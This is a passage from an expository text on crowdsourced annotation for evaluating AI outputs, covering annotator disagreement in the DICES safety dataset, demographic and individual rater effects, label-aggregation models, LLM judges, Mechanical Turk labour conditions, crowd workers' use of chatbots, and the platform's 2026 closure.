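With only two or three labels on an item, it is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because someone made a mistake or because they hold different opinions. Some datasets have dozens of labels per item, and a few also show which annotator gave each one. How much other researchers can learn depends on what the publisher releases:

| Released data | What other researchers can examine |
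|---|---|
| The majority label | Nothing about the annotators |
| The number of votes for each label | How divided people were on each item |
| Every label, with an identifier for the annotator | Each annotator's severity and confusion matrix, and whether the results depend on a few people |
| Working times and backgrounds as well | Careless work and differences between groups |

Each annotator's identifier can be an arbitrary number, as long as it stays the same across items. Most methods for detecting individual bias need it. For example, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2020), in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, used item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, to compare annotators' biases and spot outliers. This comparison is impossible with only majority labels, or even with vote counts.

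Detailed releases also have a cost, because a combination of age, gender and ethnicity can reveal who somebody is when few annotators share it.

### DICES

DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which supplied real labels for some of the simulations described earlier, is one of the most detailed releases of this kind. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, began with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They drew two samples:

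| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Labels per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Annotators removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

In DICES-350, every annotator judged every conversation. They read up to five turns and answered questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the overall rating was "unsafe". Excluding the 19 removed annotators, just over 60% of overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

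This rule makes the overall rating sensitive to mistakes. An annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions, at random, will rate 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of safe conversations as unsafe. The answers to the separate questions are therefore worth keeping, and they also show whether two annotators who rated a conversation unsafe did so for the same reason.

Safety specialists labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. The specialists also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied a company's policy more strictly than ordinary users would. Alternatively, they may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, and the labels alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

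Aroyo and colleagues removed annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. According to their published counts, 14 of the 19 people removed from DICES-350 were men. The checks excluded 23% of the men but only 8% of the women, perhaps because the men were more careless. None of the people removed were Latine. The released data include the removed annotators' labels, so other researchers can check whether the exclusions changed any comparison between groups.

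### Gender, ethnicity, age and country

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both samples together, with 252 annotators and about 101,000 ratings. They used multilevel models, which estimate group differences while allowing for the fact that each annotator gave many ratings and each conversation received many. In the simpler version, the rating that annotator $j$ gives conversation $i$ depends on

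$$z_{ij} = \beta^\top x_{ij} + a_j + c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ contains the annotator's gender, ethnicity, age group and education, and the phase of data collection. The other terms are the annotator's personal strictness $a_j$, the conversation's tendency to seem unsafe $c_i$, and random error $e_{ij}$ with a standard deviation of 1. The annotator answers "safe" if $z_{ij}$ is below one threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" in between.

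The table shows the main differences between groups. A ratio above 1 means that a group chose "unsafe" more readily than the comparison group. The last column converts each ratio into the chance that a member of the group would call a conversation unsafe if someone in the comparison group had a 10% chance of doing so.

| Comparison | Published ratio (95% interval) | Chance of "unsafe", instead of 10% |
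|---|---|---|
| South Asian and white | 3.08 (2.17 to 4.39) | 44% (31% to 58%) |
| Indigenous and white | 2.27 (1.24 to 4.23) | 32% (14% to 56%) |
| Latine and white | 1.28 (0.89 to 1.86) | 15% (8% to 25%) |
| Black and white | 1.14 (0.78 to 1.70) | 13% (6% to 23%) |
| East Asian and white | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) | 3% (1% to 6%) |
| Women and men | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.59) | 14% (10% to 21%) |

Homan and colleagues call these ratios "odds ratios", but the ratios come from a probit model. That model uses the normal distribution, so the conversion above does too. Its results match the changes in percentages that Homan and colleagues report elsewhere. Treating the ratios as odds ratios would make the differences look much smaller.

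Age had a clear effect, with younger annotators choosing "unsafe" more often (the ratio for the linear trend towards older groups was 0.67, interval 0.61 to 0.74). The difference between men and women was small and uncertain overall, but it seemed to vary with ethnicity. White women were somewhat stricter than white men, while East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men (the ratio for this reversal was 0.47, interval 0.23 to 0.93). South Asian women appeared especially strict, but the interval for their additional effect (0.87 to 2.83) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

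The models have no term for country, so they cannot separate its effect from that of ethnicity. This matters most for the South Asian annotators, whose estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 11% in the first phase of data collection to 63% in the third, while white annotators' chance rose only from 7% to 13%. The third phase had more conversations that specialists considered unsafe, which could explain a general rise. But all the annotators in that phase were in the US, whereas most of the South Asian annotators in the first phase presumably lived in India. The larger rise among South Asian annotators could therefore reflect differences between the two sets of people as well as a greater sensitivity to unsafe content.

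Some of the other groups were very small. The Indigenous category had ten people, including Native Hawaiians, American Indians and Indigenous Mexicans. Indigenous annotators who had not gone beyond high school appeared far more likely than comparable white annotators to choose "unsafe" (a ratio of 3.12), but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71.

Differences between individuals were larger than most differences between groups. After the model adjusted for demographics, annotators' strictness still had a standard deviation of about 0.9, roughly the same as the variation between conversations. Women and men differed by only 0.22 on this scale. If a typical annotator had a 10% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, an annotator of the same background who was one standard deviation stricter would have a 35% chance.

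*GRASP* (2023) also analysed DICES-350, testing whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. It found no such pattern for age or gender alone, but found one for combinations of gender and ethnicity. White men agreed with one another most and Asian women least. The result for age doesn't contradict the age effect, since young people can be stricter on average and still disagree among themselves.

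The ranking of groups by agreement depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine annotators agreed most when measured by a reliability coefficient, but white annotators agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. If white annotators said "safe" more often than others, chance agreement could explain the difference.

### Three explanations for the same split

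In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of 104 annotators, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Publishing only the majority label, "unsafe", would hide the fact that 70% of the 23 Black annotators chose it, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. A few gaps of this size would appear by chance among 350 conversations, but here the history of racist violence in the US is an obvious explanation.

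Usually the explanation is less obvious. Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking, and a chatbot recommends a device that makes an unpleasant high-pitched sound. The question for the annotators is "Is this reply harmful?", and 60 out of 100 say yes. At least three explanations would produce the same numbers:

- **Careless work:** 60 people read the reply and consider it harmful. The other 40 press "no" on everything.
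- **An ambiguous question:** Nobody knows whether harm to animals counts. Each annotator guesses, and 60 guess that it does.
- **Two groups:** All 60 dog owners say yes, and all 40 people without dogs say no.

More votes on the same item would only confirm the 60–40 split. Other data would distinguish the explanations:

| Further data | Careless work | Ambiguous question | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
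| The same people's labels on other items | The 40 always say "no" | Divided wherever animals are involved | Dog owners differ from others on items about dogs |
| Working time | Very short for the 40 | Normal | Normal |
| The same question a week later | Same answers | Many people change their answer | Same answers |
| A question that says whether animals count | The 40 still say "no" | Nearly everyone agrees | Still divided |
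| Votes by dog ownership | About 60–40 in both groups | About 60–40 in both groups | 100–0 and 0–100 |

Asking the same question again would not expose the careless workers in this example, because someone who always presses "no" is consistent. Background information is not enough by itself either, since it would not distinguish the first two explanations. DICES avoided this ambiguity because its question about harm explicitly mentions animals. Its identifiers, times and demographic data help with the other two explanations. But real disagreements often have several causes at once, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

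### One label for each group

To separate careless work from differences between groups, the *NUTMEG* model mentioned earlier extends MACE by giving each item $i$ a separate true label $T_{ik}$ for each group $k$. An annotator $j$ from group $k$ gives label $l$ with probability

$$\theta_j\,[l=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(l)$$

The bracket is 1 if $l$ is the group's label and 0 otherwise. As in MACE, $\theta_j$ is the annotator's competence, and $\xi_j$ describes which labels the annotator chooses when not paying attention. The model estimates all of these together from the labels and each annotator's group.

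Suppose a dog owner with a competence of 0.8 knows her group's label 80% of the time and otherwise presses "yes" or "no" at random. She gives the group's label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If she is the only dog owner to judge an item and the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the model assigns a 90% probability to her answer. A second, equally competent owner raises this to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%, if she agrees and lowers it to 50% if she disagrees.

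The researchers tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. A majority group made up 80% of the annotators and a minority group 20%. Ordinary methods, including majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE, recovered the majority's labels but increasingly missed the minority's as the groups diverged. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both. Its estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which can misclassify conscientious minority annotators as bad ones.

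The number of minority annotators on each item matters a great deal. In a second test, the groups held different opinions on 20% of items. The table shows how often NUTMEG found the minority's label:

| Annotators per item | Minority is 10% of the pool | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

Since the groups agreed on 80% of items, a researcher who gave the minority the majority's label on every item would be correct on about 80% of them. NUTMEG did worse than that for the smallest minority when there were three or five annotators per item. With five annotators chosen at random, 59% of items have nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the pool, so the model has to infer the group's opinion from other items. To learn what a small group thinks, a requester should recruit more of its members instead of adding annotators at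 random.

The artificial data also follow NUTMEG's unrealistic assumption that attentive members of a group never disagree. In a test on real labels, the researchers trained classifiers for politeness and offensiveness and compared their predictions with the full range of opinion in each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than the alternatives when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Many of the difficult cases, such as whether a compliment containing a swear word is offensive, had little to do with annotators' backgrounds.

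### Group differences as bias to correct

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, had observed similar differences but interpreted them in almost the opposite way. They studied comments from Wikipedia, each with labels from about ten annotators. Among comments that both groups had judged, the shares that each group called toxic were:

| Comparison | First group | Second group |
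|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Over 30 and under 30 | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Native and non-native English speakers | 16.9% | 11.8% |

Their model, GroupAnno, assumes that a comment is either toxic or not, whoever reads it. If women flag more comments than men, then the women are raising false alarms, the men are missing toxic comments, or both. The model writes an annotator's sensitivity as

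$$\text{average} + \text{effects of the annotator's groups} + \text{individual deviation}$$

and does the same for specificity. It then estimates these quantities and the true labels together with a version of the EM algorithm. One advantage is that the group effects give a starting estimate for an annotator who has labelled only a few items.

This approach makes sense when a group lacks relevant knowledge. For instance, non-native speakers may not recognise an unusual insult, and a requester would want to correct for that. It makes less sense if women and men understand a comment equally well but disagree about how rude a stranger is allowed to be.

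The accuracy tests do not show which interpretation is right. Liu and colleagues had no independent true labels for the Wikipedia data, so they used majority labels and kept only comments on which more than 80% of annotators agreed. That excludes most of the comments on which group differences could matter. On meeting transcripts whose labels annotators had agreed on in discussion, GroupAnno was right on 82.5% of items and the best existing methods on 82.3%, a difference of roughly one item out of about 430.

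### Automatic judges on divided items

When people disagree about an output, language-model judges also match them less well. In UPHELD, the dataset from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, five annotators hired through Upwork compared the content and style of each model turn with a human writer's reply, besides judging whether it was reasonable. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the data points. The researchers then measured how well language-model judges agreed with the annotators' most common answer:

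| Annotators who gave the most common answer | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect judge. If 60% of people consider a reply reasonable, a majority of five randomly chosen people will call it reasonable only 68% of the time. A judge that always gave the more popular answer would therefore match the recorded majority on 68% of such replies.

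*Artificial Hivemind* has 25 annotators per item, which makes the human average more stable. Besides the scores described earlier, its researchers collected 12,500 choices between pairs of replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of annotators who chose label $l$. Entropy is 0 if everybody agrees, 0.97 for a 60–40 split and 2.32 if people spread evenly over five scores. On the responses with the highest entropy, scores from language models, reward models and language-model judges all had a lower correlation with the average human score than on the full set.

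This result also needs some caution. A response can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone rates it highly, so the most divisive responses have averages nearer the middle of the scale. This narrower range of averages lowers the correlation even if the judges' errors are no larger. The smallest high-disagreement subset also contained only 15 responses (2% of 750).

A more direct test is to have models predict how opinion divides. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 models questions from 20 surveys and experiments and asked what share of people chose each answer. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 100 and predicting an even split across the answers scores 0. Newer models may do better. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agreed and worsened them where people were divided.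 Hu and colleagues attribute the second effect to models concentrating on fewer answers after this training.

A requester who uses an automatic judge should report its agreement with people separately for items where annotators agree and items where they disagree, because a single average will look good if most test items are easy.

### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with the labels that a majority vote would discard. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the older practice of treating annotator disagreement as noise with "perspectivist" work, which treats it as information.

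The best argument for the older practice is that a lot of disagreement is noise. Annotators often contradict themselves, so a dataset that keeps every label also keeps many mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues favour the newer approach but accept that it will have limited use unless researchers find ways to check quality without discarding disagreement. Gold questions with obvious answers are one option.

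The strongest counterargument is that an annotator's distance from the average does not show who is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator is statistically biased if her labels differ systematically from the true value, and researchers often use the average in place of that value. Social bias is prejudice against a person or group. An annotator who recognises a slur that most others have never heard will look statistically biased, although the average may reflect prejudice or ignorance.

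Annotators also disagree on questions that seem factual, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Venezuelan workers made apparent errors in labelling images because a Spanish word covered a slightly different set of objects from its English translation. In another experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say that it broke the code, perhaps because they were thinking about the consequences for the wearer.

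Few people on either side would defend a spammer's clicks as a perspective or call a dislike of swearing a mistake. The two sides differ mainly over how much disagreement would remain if annotators paid attention, understood the question and knew the relevant facts. Researchers can test this by repeating items, clarifying instructions or showing annotators a source, as in the example of the barking dog. The disagreement should nearly vanish for the painkiller dose, but probably not for the joke about drinking.

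Where disagreement remains, the requester still has to decide whose view counts. A majority vote gives a group that makes up 5% of annotators almost no influence, even on a reply that insults that group. The requester could instead require that no group finds a reply unsafe more than, say, 30% of the time. Choosing between these rules is a value judgment that more data cannot settle. According to Fleisig and colleagues, even most perspectivist researchers still test their models against majority labels, partly because the field lacks good alternatives.

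### The limits of demographic categories

Demographic data is easy to collect in a short survey, but it often explains little of the disagreement between annotators. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well. In another, race was an important predictor, but gender and education were not. Annotators' social media use and whether they considered toxic content online a problem were also very informative. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

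Group effects can also change direction between tasks. Older annotators flagged more of the Wikipedia comments, but younger annotators rated more of the DICES conversations unsafe. The lynching conversation was an exception in DICES, with 67% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest calling it unsafe. A requester who corrected for age using one dataset could make the results worse on the other.

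Even a reliable difference between group averages is weak evidence about individuals. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, inferring a person's behaviour from their group's average. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men call a reply unsafe. In a pool with equal numbers of each, someone who guesses an annotator's gender from that label will be right only 55% of the time.

It may be better to ask annotators about the attitudes and experiences that matter for the task, such as whether they own a dog. *NUTMEG* suggests another option, grouping annotators who tend to give similar labels, but does not test it. This would need many labels from each person, and the members of a group might share an opinion, a misunderstanding or a habit of choosing the first option.

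## Observation of the platforms: who does the work

The statistics in the earlier sections treat each account as one person who judges alone. If one person runs several accounts, or several people take their answers from the same source, the requester has fewer independent judgements than the table has columns.

Suppose five accounts label each output as safe or unsafe, and each person behind them is right 80% of the time. If five different people run the accounts and their errors are independent, the majority label is right on 94% of outputs. If one person runs three of the accounts and gives the same answer on each, the majority label is always that person's answer, so it is right on only 80%. Because those three accounts always agree, a Dawid–Skene model would probably assign them the highest accuracy of the five.

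Platforms have only rough ways to prevent this. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that Amazon's security system could ban workers who shared an internet address, including relatives in one household. This rule can exclude two people who would have judged independently, and it misses anyone who disguises the connection.

### A few workers do most of the work

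Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers but, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), did not say how many were still active. A single project reached far fewer workers, and the work was often divided among them as unevenly as in the story experiments. Karpinska and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the same uneven division on Mechanical Turk in general.

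A requester can calculate how much this imbalance matters. If annotator $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the ratings, differences in severity affect the average as much as they would with

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

annotators who all did equal amounts. Suppose 600 ratings come from five workers who do 60 each and 150 workers who do two each. The sum is 5 × 0.1² + 150 × (1/300)² = 0.052, so these 155 people are equivalent to about 19. If severity has a standard deviation of half a point, two such batches with different workers will typically differ by about 0.16 points for that reason alone. This could explain most of the 0.19-point gap between two days of the story experiments.

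Half of the ratings in this example also come from people who rated only two items each, too few to reveal their individual biases.

The way workers found tasks made the imbalance worse. The Atlantic (2018) described Erica, who had filled out more than 6,000 surveys on Mechanical Turk. Other workers quickly took the tasks that paid well and needed little time, so she had to watch the site constantly, without pay. Some workers used scripts to help with their work, and others shared good tasks in online groups, one of which grew to more than 2,300 members (Irani, 2025, *Turkopticon*). A well-paid evaluation could therefore fill up with people from one group, who may resemble one another more than randomly chosen workers would.

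### Approval rates and mass rejections

Most requesters were reluctant to reject work, even when it was very poor. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more. If that is right, requiring a 98% approval rate excluded only about one worker in twenty.

A few requesters instead rejected everything. Irani and Six Silberman founded Turkopticon in 2009 as a website and browser extension where workers could review requesters. It later became a worker-led advocacy group. Irani is therefore not neutral, but much of the chapter consists of workers' own statements. Sherry Stanley, who worked from a farm in West Virginia, did about 80 simple HITs for one requester, then paused to see whether they would be approved. When she next looked, she had more than 80 rejections. She wrote to the requester and to Amazon, but neither replied.

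In 2022, a company called AI Insights rejected the work on all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Irani reports that Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were a mistake but refused to compensate the workers. Under its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon was not responsible for resolving disputes between workers and requesters.

The damage to a worker's approval rate depended on how many approved tasks they already had. For someone with 100,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections, 80 new rejections would lower the rate only to 99.9%. Someone with 1,000 approved tasks would fall to 92.6% and would need another 2,920 approvals in a row to get back to 98%. An approval filter therefore shuts out some careful newcomers who worked for one bad requester.

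Turkopticon's organisers asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one requester could count against a worker, and suggested ten a day. With that limit, 80 rejections in one day would have lowered the approval rate of the worker with 1,000 approvals only to 99%. The organisers met Amazon's staff several times over three years, but Irani writes that Amazon took no concrete action.

### How pay and the fear of rejection shape answers

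More than half of the Mechanical Turk workers in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey earned less than the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser who started on the platform in 2008, cites the survey in her In These Times article *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. She adds that some requesters misdescribed the length or content of a task, and that workers could spend hours fighting for payment.

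Other workers were content. Gizmodo's *Horror Stories From Inside Amazon’s Mechanical Turk* quotes a full-time teacher who did surveys for extra money and avoided "batch work for pennies". In one survey it describes, 38% of respondents felt extremely positive about the platform. Whether workers depend on the income matters for data quality, because those who don't can more easily turn down tasks that pay too little for careful work.

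Paying per item also rewards speed. Karpinska and colleagues paid 20 cents per story. At that rate, a worker who spent 90 seconds on each story would earn $8 an hour, while one who spent 13 seconds, the median time for one of their busiest workers, would earn about $55. Raising the pay per story would raise both figures in proportion, so workers would still earn more by skimming.

The threat of having work rejected should discourage skimming, but on subjective questions it can also discourage honest answers. Suppose 30% of workers find an output offensive. Two workers who answer honestly will agree 58% of the time. If half of the minority hide their opinion because they expect the requester to reject unusual answers, agreement rises to about 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. This effect is inferred from the incentives, and its real size is unknown, but it suggests that a requester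 who studies disagreement should promise not to reject anyone's work for disagreeing.

### Contradictory answers on Mechanical Turk

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, tested whether workers were reading the questions at all. People in the US rated how far they agreed with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one statement should usually disagree with the other, so the two answers should have a negative correlation. The table counts the pairs with a statistically significant correlation in each direction:

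| Sample | People | Negative pairs | Positive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk, no filter | 400 | 0 | 26 |
| Mechanical Turk, over 500 tasks and 95% approval | 600 | 0 | 26 |

In both Mechanical Turk samples, over 96% of the pairs had a positive correlation. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.56 on Connect and −0.48 on Prolific, but 0.46 in the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample and 0.27 in the filtered one.

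The correlations become positive when people give the same answer, or nearly the same one, to a long run of questions, whereas random clicking would only have pulled them towards zero. For example, if attentive people's answers have a correlation of −0.5 and careless people's have 0.9, a sample with half of each will have a correlation of 0.2 (assuming both groups have the same average and spread). The individual data fit this explanation. Nearly half of the people in each Mechanical Turk sample gave answers that were positively correlated across the pairs, compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

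Kay then removed everyone who answered too fast, gave the same response to more than half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 47% of the unfiltered sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs still had a significant positive correlation. In the filtered sample it excluded 61%, and seven pairs remained positive. Workers with good records were excluded more often than workers in general, which suggests that earlier requesters had approved a lot of careless work.

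Kay's survey also asked people whether they were a large language model. In the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample, 37% said yes, and another 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about their language. On Connect, everyone said no. A "yes" could come from a program or from a person who did not read the question, and either would be a bad annotator.

Careless answers also undermine comparisons between groups. In the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample, 77% of workers said they were men, as did 81% in the filtered sample, 46% on Connect and 38% on Prolific. If workers answered the gender question as carelessly as the other questions, a requester comparing men's and women's labels could be comparing two arbitrary sets of accounts.

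Kay appears to have no tie to any of the platforms. Kay is the paper's only author, a psychologist with posts at Stanford University and Union College, and declares no competing interests. Union College paid for the studies.

The results come from a personality survey run on a few days in 2024, so they do not give an error rate for judgements of model outputs. In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue that good online data take considerable work and expertise on any platform, and that Mechanical Turk disappoints only researchers who expect to avoid that work. The dozen consistent summary annotators found on Mechanical Turk through intensive screening partly support this view, but Kay's samples on Connect and Prolific gave sensible answers without such effort. Kay also cites an estimate that, with the same base pay, each high-quality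 respondent cost $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific.

### Workers who use language models

A worker can also read the instructions carefully and then let a chatbot do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure how common this was. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, and analysed 46 summaries by 44 workers.

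A classifier for detecting AI use was trained on summaries that workers had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. In tests, it was right 99% of the time. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled most as AI-written. These results support the method well, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence intervals run from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower one.

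The Next Web later reported that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their tasks. The study supports a narrower claim about one tedious writing task that suits a chatbot unusually well.

The same group found similar use on Prolific a month later. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers used a language model for the same kind of summary. Some of these researchers work at Prolific, though the result is unfavourable to the company. In a second experiment with 720 workers, directly asking them not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image together reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 who had left clear traces of AI use admitted it.

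By 2025, Prolific and Mechanical Turk differed widely in suspected AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people in the US a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded pasting, typing and switches between browser tabs. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for a written answer, although all the participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they found no sign that anyone did. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but produced worse answers.

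*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 people who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen AI-generated ones. A respondent could say yes after seeing one suspicious answer, so the survey doesn't show what share of answers came from AI. The paper also cites Westwood's 2025 finding that AI agents can pass the attention checks in surveys.

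All of these estimates concern written answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks a button leaves no text to classify. Annotators could use AI less for ratings, because clicking is already quick, or more, because AI use is harder to detect there.

### Agreement that comes from a shared model

The main problem for detecting bias is that people who consult the same model no longer judge independently. In the second summary experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues measured a text similarity of 45.6% for summaries that looked AI-written and 27.1% for the others. The summaries that looked AI-written also kept more of the abstract's key terms, so a requester who checked each summary separately might have preferred them. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-generated answers, 14 named high similarity between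 workers' answers as a sign.

A simple model shows what this does to the statistics. Suppose half of the outputs are safe and half unsafe, and every worker is right 80% of the time. A share $m$ of workers copy the answers of one language model, which is also right 80% of the time, and the others judge independently. Two workers both copy with probability $m^2$, so the correlation between their errors is $m^2$, and the formula for the effective number of annotators gives the third column:

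| Share who copy the model | Average kappa | Effective number of five annotators | Majority label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 5.0 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 4.8 | 94% |
| One third | 0.43 | 3.5 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 1.4 | 81% |

The shares roughly match the estimates for written tasks on Prolific in 2025, on both platforms in 2023 and on Mechanical Turk in 2025. As copying spreads, kappa more than doubles while the majority label becomes less accurate, so a requester who judged quality by agreement would conclude that the annotators had improved.

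The copied answers would also distort estimates of individual bias, as other shared errors do, and could make honest workers look error-prone. If the requester wanted human labels to test an AI judge, the test would become partly circular.

A requester can use gold questions to look for copying. Two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time should both miss about one of 20 gold questions, because 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If they both copy a model that is right 80% of the time, they should both miss about four. Hard questions also lead independent workers to miss the same items, so a requester should compare each pair of workers with other pairs on the same questions. Asking several language models the gold questions would also help, because a worker whose mistakes exactly match one model's probably used a language model.

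### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026. In late August, Amazon announced in a banner on the site that the platform would close completely on September 30. Kauffman writes that only some workers saw the banner at first, and that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon followed with an email on August 27. The only reason Amazon gave was that it had made an assessment.

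Mechanical Turk closed as planned. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, its services for labelling data and reviewing model outputs.

Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). For academic work, the closest substitutes are Prolific and Connect, where researchers still post tasks to a large pool of workers. The university ethics board at William & Mary told researchers they could use Prolific instead. Of the 100 experienced researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 had already used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk.

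AI developers had largely moved on as well. Pawloski lists Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific among the competitors that took over the work. The Next Web says the newer companies sell curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk offered tasks at a few cents each to almost anyone. A requester who needs pharmacists can try to hire them through one of these companies instead of looking for them in a general crowd.

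Kay reports that Prolific pays at least $8.00 an hour and Connect at least $6.50, while the minimum on Mechanical Turk is one cent per assignment. Kay also says that Prolific and Connect regularly screen their users for careless answers. Much less is clear about the companies with curated workforces. The articles in The Next Web and TechRepublic say that these companies offer specialists, but not how the companies choose them, what they earn or how many work on a typical project. A requester should ask for these details and for a stable identifier for each annotator, since "five experts per item" could mean the same five people throughout or a different five each time.

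Vetting annotators may prevent careless clicking but still leave errors that they share. If a company trains all its annotators with the same guidelines and keeps those who agree with its answer key, they will tend to repeat any mistakes in the guidelines and the key. Hiring a second pool from another company is a sensible check, but some annotators may be in both pools. Irani writes that Mechanical Turk workers were already doing similar work on several platforms before the closure.
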